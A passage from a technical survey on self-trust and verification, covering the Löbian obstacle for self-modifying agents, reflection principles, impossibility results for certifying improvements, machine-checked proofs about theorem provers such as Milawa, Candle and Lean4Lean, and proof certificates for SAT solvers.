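The first two claims describe the environment and the fallbacks, and Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves them. The third looks easy. By reading the successor's code, T can establish that the successor either takes its fallback action or takes an action for which it has found a proof in T′. In the first case the two values are equal. In the second, T′ proves that the action is at least as good as the fallback. To finish the argument, T must get from "T′ proves it" to "it is so", and for that it needs

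for every n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)

where φ(n) says that the action numbered n is at least as good as the new fallback.

If T′ is the same theory as T, then by Löb's theorem T can prove this statement only if it already proves φ(n) for every n, which would make the new fallback the worst policy available. The proof therefore fails when both theories are ZFC, and the agent cannot use it to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. The agent could accept any particular proof that the successor showed it, but it must decide whether to approve the successor before the successor has found any proofs.

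Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for programs that rewrite themselves once they prove the rewrite is better, have an additional difficulty. They continue unchanged by default, so they must compare each rewrite with their own future behaviour. T cannot rule out its own inconsistency, and an inconsistent verifier might accept any policy, including the best one by luck. The machine therefore cannot prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

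### The procrastination paradox

If an agent has an axiom that whatever its successor proves is true, and the successor uses the same theory, then by Gödel's theorem that theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show that this inconsistency does not depend on an obscure self-referential sentence.

An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It presses unless it can prove that waiting is just as good. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is just as good. If such proofs are always correct, the button gets pressed in both cases, so waiting now is as good as pressing. The agent therefore waits, and because the same reasoning applies at every later step, nobody ever presses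 the button.

An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot complete this argument, so it falls back on pressing the button. The Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake here, and a good solution must remove it without bringing back the paradox. The paradox is not limited to formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that it reappears in almost the same form in a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities.

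### Partial ways out

The simplest repair uses a different theory for each successor. Let T0 be ZFC, and let each Tn+1 add to Tn the axioms "if Tn proves φ, then φ". An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T0 and cannot approve another in this way. Starting with a higher-numbered theory allows more rewrites, but still a finite number, and each successor can prove less than the one before.

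Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each Tn proves that certain conclusions of Tn+1 are true. An AI can move from Tn to Tn+1 each time it rewrites itself, so the rewrites need never stop. Each theory must lack some theorem of the theory before it, because if Tn+1 could prove everything that Tn proves, it would prove its own consistency, which a consistent theory of this kind cannot do. The construction covers only statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a computer can decide ψ for any given k and ℓ. "Up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world" can be such a ψ if the environment is computable.

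Such statements resemble safety properties, because if one is false, some particular ℓ is a counterexample. "Someone eventually presses the button" is a liveness property, which no single ℓ can disprove. Fallenstein and Soares compare expected utilities by giving later rewards less weight, with weights that have a finite sum. Rewards beyond a given date can then change the result by at most a known amount, so the comparison becomes a claim about every finite horizon and has the required form.

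*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements another approach in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). The paper distinguishes inner HOL, a formal description of the logic, from outer HOL, the logic in which they reason about that description. An earlier theorem states that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models. Their software builds a model in which the inner symbols mean the same as the outer ones. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in that model and therefore holds in outer HOL.

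The outer proof must assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size too large to reach from smaller sets, either by taking the set of all subsets of one or by combining fewer than that many of them. Set theorists commonly study this assumption, but HOL cannot prove it. The inner proofs cannot use it either. If they assume n nested inaccessible cardinals, the outer proof must assume n + 1.

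A method called model polymorphism makes this loss harmless. Take an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with any new version that comes with a suitable proof. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and every version it permits, behaves safely through t updates. The current version requires a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested inaccessible cardinals implies Safe(t, v). The reflection principle then gives Safe(t, v), assuming t + 1 such cardinals exist. This shows that the current version is safe through t + 1 updates, since one of them is the change to v. Each update uses up one cardinal and one unit of t, so the new version can require the same kind of proof for its own successor.

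The full argument needs t nested inaccessible cardinals for every t. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still stronger assumption, guarantees them. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the reflection proofs but left building a self-modifying system for later work. They also note that developers need to verify the proof checker and establish one reflection principle only once if every update must leave the checker and the replacement mechanism unchanged. Model polymorphism is for systems that may also change the replacement mechanism.

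### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, draw a broader conclusion from similar self-reference. Their AI system receives an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains. They define three properties:

- The system is accurate if, for every instance, it either answers correctly or abstains. If it is randomized, any answer it gives with non-zero probability must be correct.
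- A set of people H trusts the system if everyone in H assumes that it is accurate.
- The system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system can also solve that instance with non-zero probability.

They prove that no system has all three. In the simplest case, the system A judges whether programs halt, is deterministic, and always gives a verdict. One can write a program G that runs A on G's own code, loops forever if A answers that G halts, and halts immediately otherwise. If A answered that G halts, G would loop and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so G halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this way that G halts, but A cannot reach the same verdict.

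Versions of the result cover planning, graph search and checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state. In graph search, the system would need almost as many steps as the size of the graph, while the human proof has a fixed length. Another version requires rough calibration instead of perfect accuracy, so the system's stated probability that a program halts must be within 0.25 of the real one. Under that requirement, the system always abstains on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

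The theorem is correct, but it uses "human-level" in an unusual sense, because the definitions do not require the human's proof and the system's answer to start from the same assumptions. The person who solves G uses the premise that A is accurate, which A cannot use about itself. A second AI system that assumes A is accurate could also solve G. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an improved system could do so, but reply that it would have a problem program of its own. People would have one too, if a program could ask a person for a verdict and then do the opposite.

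Trust here is also only an assumption and may be mistaken. If A is inaccurate, the human "proof" that G halts has a false premise and its conclusion may be false. The definitions also don't depend on how many problems a system solves. A system that misses one instance lacks human-level reasoning under them, even if it outperforms every mathematician on all the others. Panigrahy and Sharan say that the result is about the worst case and that they do not argue that human reasoning is strictly superior.

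### No universal test for improvement

An agent might avoid proofs and use an automated test to check whether each proposed update is better. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no such test can be right about every update. The test, called a certifier, takes the current program p and a candidate q, always halts, and approves or rejects q. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise. The certifier is sound if it approves only real improvements and complete if it approves all of them.

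Let p be a program that outputs 0. A standard theorem of computability lets us write a candidate q that runs the certifier on p and q itself, then outputs 0 if the certifier approves q and 1 if it rejects q. Any answer the certifier gives is therefore wrong, since it either approves a program no better than p or rejects an improvement. Randomness does not help, because if a randomized certifier always halted and erred with probability at most 1/3, we could simulate every possible sequence of its coin tosses and obtain a deterministic certifier that never erred.

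Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what programs compute. They go further and show that searching a list of proposals for just one improvement can fail in the same way. They also formalized their main theorems in Lean.

It is easy to make a certifier only sound or only complete, since rejecting everything makes it sound and approving everything makes it complete. A more useful way to make it sound is to approve only changes that come with a proof of improvement, as Fallenstein and Soares's agent does, but any such test misses infinitely many real improvements.

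Both guarantees become possible if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps and the test examines finitely many candidates. The test can then run them all, and a candidate that runs the test inside itself runs out of time. But a program can improve on the bounded score without improving on the real one. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that replace slow correct answers with fast correct answers on fewer tasks. With ten tasks, the number solved within the time limit rises from 0 to 5 over five updates, while the number solved given enough time falls from 10 to 5. The test approves each update without any candidate deceiving it.

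### Proofs from a stronger theory and proofs about particular programs

A stronger theory can often certify a system that cannot certify itself. ZFC proves that PA is consistent. John Harrison gave two consistency proofs for the HOL Light prover, one using a strengthened theory to carry out the proof and the other weakening the system being checked. A sceptic can ask what justifies the stronger theory, as with modus ponens, but someone who already accepts set theory assumes nothing new by using it to check a weaker prover. In practice, ordinary mistakes in rules and programs are a much larger risk than a flaw in the axioms of ZFC.

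Developers can establish much of what they want to know about a checker without reflection. "This program accepts only derivations that follow the rules of T" is a claim about strings rather than truth, and T may well be able to prove it about its own checker. The Milawa prover replaces its own checker based on a related proof that the new checker accepts only what the old rules could prove. A self-modifying agent could use the same test for changes to its verifier, but its designers would have to supply the belief that the theorems of T are true, since the agent could not prove it.

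The undecidability results are even less restrictive. They rule out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, but developers can write a program whose behaviour is easy to prove, as Lamport did with the message buffer, or reject any program that arrives without a proof. Gödel's and Löb's theorems, by contrast, concern particular sentences that a particular theory cannot prove. The Löbian obstacle can therefore block approval of a single successor, however simple its code, so restricting the class of programs does not remove it. The agent needs either stronger axioms than its successor or a weaker property to prove.

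## Machine-checked proofs about whole theorem provers

A soundness proof for a set of rules does not cover the program that applies them. A theorem prover may contain many thousands of lines of search procedures, and a mistake in any of them could make it report a false statement as proved. Since the 1970s, designers have reduced this risk by letting only a small part of the program create theorems. Researchers have also used provers to verify other provers. The proofs for two of these, Milawa and Candle, extend to the machine code that the processor runs.

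### A kernel that alone can create theorems

Robin Milner and colleagues introduced the design in a prover called Edinburgh LCF, named after its "Logic of Computable Functions". Its programming language, ML, lets a programmer hide how values of a given type are built. In an LCF-style prover, "theorem" is such a type, and only functions in the kernel can create theorems. Each of these functions applies one inference rule. For example, the function for modus ponens takes the theorems A → B and A, checks that the two copies of A match, and returns the theorem B. The rest of the program can call these functions in any order, so a faulty search procedure may fail or prove an unwanted theorem, but it cannot create one that the rules do not permit. Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, compares this with an operating system, where only the kernel runs in privileged mode.

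Harrison's prover, HOL Light, has a kernel of about 400 lines of OCaml, a dialect of ML. The prover uses a higher-order logic, which extends first-order logic with quantification over functions and predicates and gives every expression a type. The kernel has ten inference rules, three axioms and two principles for adding definitions.

Even 400 lines of code can contain a mistake. Almost all the implementation bugs that Harrison knew of in HOL provers involved renaming variables. HOL treats variables with the same name but different types as different variables. For example, the function λx:bool. x:α takes a truth value called x and returns the *other* x, which has type α, so it ignores its input. The kernel can prove that applying this function to a truth value y gives the other x.

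HOL also lets us replace the type variable α with any type, including bool. If the kernel does this without renaming anything, the two variables called x become one, and the function turns into λx:bool. x:bool, which returns its input. The theorem then reduces to y = x for any truth values x and y, so true equals false. To prevent this, the kernel must rename the input variable first, which HOL Light does with fairly involved backtracking code.

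### Logic, source code and machine code

Myreen and Davis (2014), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, split the correctness of a prover into three claims:

- The logic is sound.
- The source code follows the logic, so the program accepts only what the rules can derive.
- The runtime, the software that executes the source code, does so correctly.

A gap in any of them can lead the prover to accept a false theorem. The renaming bug above would violate the claim about source code, while an invalid rule such as affirming the consequent would violate the claim about the logic, even if the program implemented the rule correctly.

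Harrison worked on the first two claims. He rewrote the kernel's functions as definitions inside HOL, keeping close to the OCaml code, and gave the logic a meaning in set theory, where each type stands for a non-empty set and each expression stands for a member of its type's set. He then proved by induction that the inference rules are sound. As one case of the induction, he proved that the backtracking code for replacing type variables preserves the meaning of expressions. He wrote that his practical worries were about this part.

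He carried out the proof in HOL Light itself. Gödel's theorem rules out a proof in HOL of HOL's own consistency, so Harrison proved two neighbouring results:

- HOL with one additional axiom proves that ordinary HOL is consistent.
- Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

The axiom of infinity states that a basic type, the "individuals", has infinitely many members. Without it, we can interpret the individuals as a set with one member. Every type built from individuals and truth values is then finite, and all these finite sets fit inside one infinite set, which ordinary HOL can prove exists. With the axiom of infinity, we must interpret the individuals as an infinite set, and the types built from them require its power set, the power set of that, and so on. HOL cannot prove that there is a set large enough to hold them all, so the extra axiom asserts that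 there is one. Ordinary set theory can easily prove that such a set exists.

The weaker result is still useful because a consistency proof for the smaller system would expose a renaming bug like the one above, which produces a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity.

HOL Light might have "proved" these results only because of a bug. Harrison argued that a bug nobody had noticed elsewhere was unlikely to show up in just this proof. HOL Light could also export its proofs for checking in Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a differently organised program.

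Harrison's proof left out the principles of definition and parts of OCaml's behaviour. At that time, an OCaml program could alter a string after creating it. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains that someone could therefore edit a theorem to state something other than what the kernel had proved. Harrison also translated the OCaml code into HOL by hand, and no proof connected the two versions. *Metamath Zero* (2019), which describes another project to build a prover that verifies itself, calls this translation "unverified and slightly nontrivial in places".

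### Milawa: from the logic to x86 code

Myreen and Davis proved all three claims for Milawa, a prover Davis had written in Lisp. Its kernel has about 2,000 lines, and its logic describes recursive functions on numbers, symbols and pairs. This logic is considerably weaker than HOL, so the HOL4 prover can prove it sound without an extra axiom.

The soundness proof is by induction, with cases for 13 inference rules and 56 axioms. Most cases were routine. The hardest was Milawa's induction rule, which allows induction along an ordering longer than that of the natural numbers. The rule is sound only if this ordering has no infinite descending sequence, which other researchers had already proved in HOL4.

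Definitions needed a separate argument, because each new function adds an equation to the logic. No function satisfies f(n) = f(n) + 1, so Milawa could derive a contradiction if it accepted that equation as a definition. Milawa therefore requires a proof that the function being defined terminates. Myreen and Davis showed that such a proof guarantees that some function satisfies the definition. Soundness doesn't require termination, though. A function defined by f(n) = f(n + 1) never returns an answer, but the equation is harmless because any constant function satisfies it. Myreen and Davis proved that Milawa could safely accept definitions of this form without a termination proof, but they did not add the feature to the kernel, because their machine-code theorem requires the program to terminate.

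Milawa can also replace its own proof checker. The initial checker accepts only proofs written in primitive steps, which makes them very long. A user can write a new checker that takes larger steps, such as rewriting a whole formula at once. Before Milawa installs it, the user must prove that every formula provable with the new checker also has a proof that the initial checker would accept. The user can repeat this process, and Milawa's standard start-up sequence does so until it has installed a powerful automated prover.

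The current checker must accept this proof before the switch. To show that we can trust what it accepts, Myreen and Davis used the invariant that the current checker always accepts only formulas derivable by the 13 rules. If the invariant holds before a switch, the required statement about the new checker is derivable, and is therefore true by the soundness theorem in HOL4. The new checker then also accepts only derivable formulas, so the invariant still holds. Milawa never has to prove its own soundness, because that proof is done in HOL4.

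Harrison had translated the source code by hand. Myreen and Davis instead had HOL4 read the text of Milawa's Lisp kernel and turn it into logical definitions, with a proof at each stage that the definitions match the program. They then combined this with their earlier verification of Jitawa, a Lisp runtime written in x86 machine code. According to the final theorem, if Jitawa starts with enough memory and runs the Milawa kernel on any input for which it terminates, it either stops with an error message or prints only theorems that are true in Milawa's logic.

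The work uncovered two small mistakes in Milawa, neither of which seemed able to produce a false theorem. The table of how many inputs each function takes was missing an entry, and the kernel accepted some malformed lists of parameters. These lists could probably have caused undefined behaviour on an ordinary Lisp system, so a proof about the source code alone might not have been enough to show that they were harmless.

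### From self-formalised HOL to Candle

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (2016), Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended Harrison's work to all of HOL Light's logic, including definitions of new types and constants. They made each theorem relative to a context, which lists the definitions and axioms in force, and proved that adding any permitted definition to a consistent context keeps it consistent.

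Kumar and colleagues also replaced the axiom that Harrison had added to HOL with an explicit assumption in their theorems about what a universe of sets must satisfy. This separates soundness from consistency. HOL can prove its own rules sound because that statement does not require any model to exist. Consistency does require a model, so the consistency theorem for full HOL assumes a universe that contains an infinite set.

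Writing out the semantics in this detail also exposed several errors in an earlier formal description of HOL, written for the ProofPower prover. Nobody had proved anything about that description, which is probably why the errors had gone unnoticed.

To link the logic to a program, Kumar and colleagues wrote the kernel as functions in HOL and used a tool to translate them into CakeML, a dialect of ML with a precise mathematical definition. The tool produces a proof with each translation. This verified the kernel, but not yet the whole prover. Users of an LCF-style prover write new ML code while it is running, and the prover compiles and executes this code in the same process as the kernel. The design depends on such code being unable to create theorems except through the kernel, and nobody had proved this for a HOL prover.

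*A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson 2022) describes how Abrahamsson, Kumar, Magnus Myreen and Thomas Sewell proved that Candle, a version of HOL Light written in CakeML, is sound. They again use an invariant, this time over every value in the running program. A value is acceptable if any theorem inside it is derivable in the current context and any types and terms inside it are well formed. Code outside the kernel can only copy these values and pass them around. When it calls a kernel function with acceptable values, the earlier proofs about the kernel show that the result is also acceptable.

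Candle checks user code before running it, and rejects any that tries to build a theorem directly or write to an output channel reserved for the kernel. The team proved that the loop that reads, compiles and runs this code satisfies the same restrictions. They then executed the CakeML compiler inside HOL4's logic to get a theorem that Candle's source code compiles to a specific sequence of bytes. Because they had already verified the compiler, the guarantee also holds for the machine code: every theorem that Candle writes to the reserved channel is derivable in HOL.

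The theorem has to refer to a special channel because users can make Candle print anything on the screen, including a line that looks like a theorem. They can also replace the code that displays formulas. The kernel therefore has its own printing function, which prints the theorem and its context in a form that is hard to read but unambiguous.

Verification can also weaken the case for keeping a kernel small. Most HOL provers prove that 5 + 9 + 1 = 15 through a long series of tiny rewriting steps, because their developers do not want to add a calculator to the trusted code. Abrahamsson and Myreen added one to Candle's kernel and proved it correct, making some calculations several orders of magnitude faster. An earlier verified proof checker built on the same kernel ran about 4.7 times slower than the fastest unverified version of a similar tool, and spent around half its time reading and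 writing data.

In 2022, Candle could run most of the scripts that HOL Light loads at start-up, but the team had not finished porting the basic libraries. An extended account of the project, *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025), presents the same guarantee down to machine code.

### Lean and Rocq

No comparable theorem exists for Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). Both use dependent type theory, in which a type can mention particular values, such as "lists of length n". A statement is a type, a proof is an expression of that type, and the kernel checks a proof by working out the expression's type. To do this, it must often decide whether two expressions, such as 2 + 2 and 4, are equal by computation. Their kernels are therefore more complicated than HOL Light's, and the theory behind them is harder.

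MetaRocq, which older papers call MetaCoq, is a project to formalise Rocq's type theory in Rocq and verify a type checker for it. The team proved their checker correct and complete for a large part of the theory, so it accepts exactly the well-typed expressions in that part. These proofs assume that computation in the theory always terminates. They also take for granted the check that recursive definitions are well behaved. Carneiro notes in *Lean4Lean* (2024) that this check has been a source of soundness bugs in Rocq. Abrahamsson describes how the team also verified their tool for turning the checker into an executable program, but that proof only covers the translation to a simple mathematical language, not to OCaml. In 2024, Carneiro reported that MetaRocq could not yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacked two features that the library uses.

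Carneiro took the opposite order with Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean 4 written in Lean, building the complete checker first and leaving most of the proofs for later. In the 2024 tests, it checked all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for Lean's own kernel, which is written in C++. Lean4Lean's code follows the C++ kernel closely, and most of the peculiarities Carneiro found in one were also in the other. Because the two are so similar, a proof about Lean4Lean is good evidence about the C++ kernel, but Lean4Lean is less useful as an independent check, since both programs may share a mistake.

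One obstacle is unique typing, the property that any two types of the same expression are equal by computation. The proof that the checker is correct needs some form of this property. Carneiro published a proof of unique typing in 2019 but later found an error. The proof sorted derivations into numbered levels and required that substituting a level-j expression into a level-i expression give a result at level max(i, j), but the result is only guaranteed to be at level i + j. Carneiro therefore downgraded unique typing to a conjecture.

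The error does not undermine the argument that Lean's logic is sound, because Carneiro had another way to build the model that does not use unique typing. The soundness argument assumes ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. It covered Lean 3 but does not directly cover some features added in Lean 4.

Lean's type theory also allows computations that never end. Lean4Lean therefore stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, a limit high enough for all of Mathlib. The limit can make the checker reject a valid proof but not accept an invalid one.

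By 2026, the project had proved parts of the checker correct, and Carneiro (2026) reports that the work had already uncovered one soundness bug, which was then fixed. The abstract for *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), a January talk at POPL, still described the soundness of Lean's logic as unformalised. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (September 2026) translates a fragment of Lean into the language of another checker. It cites a partly formal proof of unique typing for a smaller theory and describes the proof for all of Lean as ongoing. For now, confidence in a Lean proof rests on a written argument about the logic, testing, and agreement between separate checkers, rather than on a theorem about the program.

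### What a user of Candle still has to assume

Candle's theorem covers far more than any result for Lean, but it is a theorem of HOL4. If HOL were inconsistent, HOL4 could prove Candle correct whether it was or not. HOL4's implementation is also unverified. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the objection that they trusted one prover to verify a simpler one. They reply that other programs can check proofs exported from HOL4, and that formalising a prover uncovers mistakes in any case. They also suggest replaying the proof in the verified prover itself, although in 2019 *Metamath Zero* noted that Candle could not yet handle many of the techniques used in the proof of the CakeML compiler. Even a successful replay would not guarantee that the prover is correct, since a broken checker might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness.

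The theorem guarantees that every theorem Candle prints is derivable in HOL, which is slightly weaker than guaranteeing that Candle never proves anything false. Concluding that the printed theorems never contradict each other requires a model of HOL, and so the assumption about infinite sets that HOL4 cannot prove. Nearly all mathematicians would accept that assumption. Milawa's theorem does not need it because Milawa's logic is weaker.

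Both theorems describe a mathematical model of a processor. Candle's theorem assumes that the right machine code is already in memory and that the processor is about to execute its first instruction. The proof does not cover the operating system, which must load the program correctly, or physical faults such as a defective chip or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. Harrison thought such faults rare enough to ignore for most purposes, but admitted that he had no fully satisfactory answer for someone who doubts the hardware or the operating system.

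The proof also does not cover the software that receives Candle's output. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the reserved channel is a C function that prints to the ordinary output by default and that users can edit. People who instead read theorems in the usual display format rely on unverified display code. On the input side, unverified code translates what the user types into a formula, so Candle may correctly prove a statement other than the one the user intended. Abrahamsson's earlier proof checker has a similar limitation. It reads a recorded proof and prints the resulting theorem, but the user cannot specify the expected theorem, so a mistake in the recording could produce a different true theorem.

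Finally, a printed theorem holds only relative to its context, so a false axiom in that context can still lead to a false conclusion. The consistency theorem of Kumar and colleagues rules out contradictions from definitions, but it does not cover new axioms. Even without new axioms, a user could define "overflow" so that no tank ever meets the definition, and no theorem about the prover can show that a definition matches what people mean by the word.

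## Certificates checked answer by answer

The theorems about Milawa and Candle cover everything those programs will ever print, but each required a long proof about one piece of software. The fastest solvers have no such proof and change with every release, and nobody knows how to write one for a language model. Users of these systems can instead require a proof with every answer and check it with a much smaller program. They then don't have to trust the system that produced the answer, so it can be large, fast and unreliable.

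Logicians call this the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the proof-checking project Automath in the 1960s. A prover meets the criterion if it produces proofs that a small, simple program can check independently. An LCF-style kernel need not record its steps, but a prover that meets the de Bruijn criterion must output the proof, so sceptics can check it with a program written by someone else.

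### What an accepted certificate guarantees

Let F be a formula and π a file that supposedly proves that no assignment of true and false to F's letters makes F true. A checker is sound if

for every F and every π, if the checker accepts π for F, then F is unsatisfiable.

An accepted π is equally good evidence whether it came from a solver with a bug, a language model or a random number generator, because this statement holds regardless of which program wrote π.

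Acceptance establishes the answer for F only, and the same solver may be wrong or run forever on the next formula. A rejection does not show that the answer was wrong, because the proof may have a small gap or use a step that the checker does not support. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that a checker with a hidden trigger for rejecting valid proofs would still satisfy its soundness theorem. Certificates therefore leave the user with no answer instead of a wrong one, which helps only if the user has time to wait or ask again.

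A solver's answer that F is satisfiable needs no special certificate, because the solver can give the assignment and anyone can check it by substituting the values. There is no such assignment to check when the solver reports that F is unsatisfiable, which is often the answer that matters for safety, such as "no input makes this program crash".

### A SAT certificate in full

A SAT solver decides whether a propositional formula is satisfiable. Its input is a list of clauses, each of which joins letters or negated letters with "or", and an assignment must make every clause true. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, gives an example with six clauses, which we can write with the letters p, q and r:

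1. p ∨ q ∨ r
2. p ∨ q ∨ ¬r
3. p ∨ ¬q
4. ¬p ∨ q
5. ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ r
6. ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬r

A solver tries out values, and when it reaches a contradiction, it records a new clause that rules out the combination that caused it. The certificate lists these new clauses. In the LRAT format, each clause comes with hints, which are the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it.

To check a new clause, the checker assumes that every literal (a letter or negated letter) in it is false and then goes through the hints in order. If all but one of the literals in a hinted clause are false, the remaining one must be true. This inference is called unit propagation. The check succeeds if every literal in the last hinted clause is false.

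| No. | New clause | Hints | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | p ∨ q | 1, 2 | Assume ¬p and ¬q. Clause 1 forces r. Clause 2 is false. |
| 8 | p | 7, 3 | Assume ¬p. Clause 7 forces q. Clause 3 is false. |
| 9 | ¬p ∨ ¬q | 5, 6 | Assume p and q. Clause 5 forces r. Clause 6 is false. |
| 10 | ¬p | 9, 4 | Assume p. Clause 9 forces ¬q. Clause 4 is false. |
| 11 | (empty) | 8, 10 | Assume nothing. Clause 8 forces p. Clause 10 is false. |

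An assignment that made clauses 1 and 2 true and clause 7 false would have to make r both true and false. So every assignment that satisfies clauses 1 and 2 also satisfies clause 7, and the same reasoning applies to each later line. The last clause is empty, and no assignment can make an empty clause true, so no assignment satisfies the original six clauses. This is the same induction over derivations as before, with unit propagation as the only rule.

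The line for clause 7 in the file is "7 1 2 0 1 2 0". It contains the clause's number, its letters (p is 1 and q is 2), a zero, the hints and another zero. Szeider's version also deletes clause 2 after line 8 and clause 7 after line 9 to save memory. Deleting a clause only removes a constraint, so it cannot create a contradiction.

DRAT, an older format, has no hints, so the checker must search for the clauses that propagate. The search makes the checker slower and harder to verify. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, describes a checker, verified in the ACL2 theorem prover, that processed 68,667 added clauses in less than nine seconds.

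Both formats also permit steps that are not truth-preserving. If the only clause is p ∨ q, a solver may add the clause p because ¬p occurs nowhere in the formula. The new clause doesn't follow from the formula, since q alone could be true. But changing p to true in any assignment that satisfies the formula satisfies the new clause as well as the original one. The step therefore preserves satisfiability, which is enough to ensure that a satisfiable formula never leads to the empty clause.

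The same step can be unsound when the letters have a fixed meaning. If p means n > 0 and q means n < 0, the clauses q and p ∨ q are both true when n is −1. Neither clause contains ¬p, but adding p makes the clauses contradictory. Philipp's format for formulas about numbers therefore excludes these steps.

### Scale and cost

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether we can divide the natural numbers into two parts so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that we cannot, using 800 processor cores for about two days. Their method splits the problem into many cases, called cubes, by fixing the values of some letters. A solver refutes each cube, and another check shows that the cubes cover every assignment. The DRAT proof took up almost 200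 terabytes, and they published a 68-gigabyte file from which others could reconstruct it. Szeider found the project page's link to that file dead in August 2026, so a sceptic who wants the proof may have to repeat the computation.

At first, checking a proof of this size took much more computing time than finding it. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), solving the problem again took 508 CPU days, adding hints to the proof took 871, and checking it with a verified checker took 2,608. The hints enlarged the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes.

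Newer solvers write the hints themselves, and a checker can read them while the solver is still running. *Happy Ending* (2024) reports the first use of this method, in a proof that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. The solver CaDiCaL sent its certificates straight to a verified checker, so they didn't have to be stored, and the checking added little time.

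Szeider re-solved the hexagon problem in 2026 and streamed the certificates into Lean. The certificates totaled 174 terabytes across 312,418 cubes, and every one passed. Szeider estimates that checking took 21 percent as much CPU time as solving. But the run did not produce a Lean theorem, because the early version of the tool recorded the results as axioms that contradicted one another.

Szeider's largest completed theorem is that if we colour the numbers from 1 to 312 with two colours, there are always three evenly spaced numbers in the first colour or eighteen in the second, and that 311 numbers are not enough to force this. The proof required 25.9 terabytes of certificates, 4,045 CPU hours of solving and 1,087 of checking. Checking can also take longer than solving, as it did for a problem about Keller graphs, where solving took 51 hours and checking took 199.

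These Lean theorems depend on more trusted code than an ordinary Lean proof. Lean's kernel ran out of memory when replaying each step of a certificate of only 63 megabytes, so Szeider instead runs a verified checker as compiled code, and Lean records its verdict as an axiom without repeating the calculation. A bug in Lean's compiler could therefore lead Lean to accept a false theorem. But the tool also lets users prove inside Lean that the clauses correctly express the original mathematical problem. The certificates alone cannot establish this, and for the triples proof people had to take it on trust.

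Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023), in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, argue that a checker deserves more trust than a solver because it is much easier to write, so people can audit its code, and because several checkers have formal proofs of their algorithms. An unverified compiler could still introduce a bug, so they build their own checker, cake_lpr, with CakeML's verified compiler. They prove that if cake_lpr prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the input file contains an unsatisfiable formula, assuming the processor and operating system behave as modelled. The theorem allows the program to run out of memory without giving a verdict.

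The stronger guarantee makes checking somewhat slower. On a 276-megabyte certificate, Szeider measured 8.3 seconds of CPU time for cake_lpr and 2.8 for an unverified checker. The fastest verified checker, lrat_isa, took 0.7 seconds on a compact version of the same file, but its guarantee does not cover the machine code. A 58.7-gigabyte certificate took the solver 294 minutes to produce and cake_lpr 43 minutes to check. That is fast enough for most purposes, and CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists cake_lpr among the tools that check solvers' answers in the annual SAT competitions.

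### Certificates for programs, arithmetic and neural networks

George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to untrusted software in 1996 and called it proof-carrying code. An operating system publishes a safety policy, such as which memory addresses a program may read, and the program's supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. The operating system works out from the program itself what the proof must establish, so a valid proof about a different program fails the check. If someone tampers with the file in transit, the program either fails the check or still obeys the policy. Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that select network data. Checking each proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filter then ran without further safety checks. The main difficulty was producing the proofs.

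Many program verifiers now rely on SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which extend SAT solving to statements about numbers, functions and data structures. Their certificates combine unit propagation with steps specific to each subject. For linear arithmetic, the certificate can be a list of multipliers. For example, the inequalities 2x + y ≤ 4, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 1 contradict each other. If we rewrite the last two as −x ≤ −2 and −y ≤ −1, multiply the three by 1, 2 and 1, and add them, we get 0 ≤ −1, which is false. Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only a few multiplications and additions. By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities contradict each other over the real numbers.

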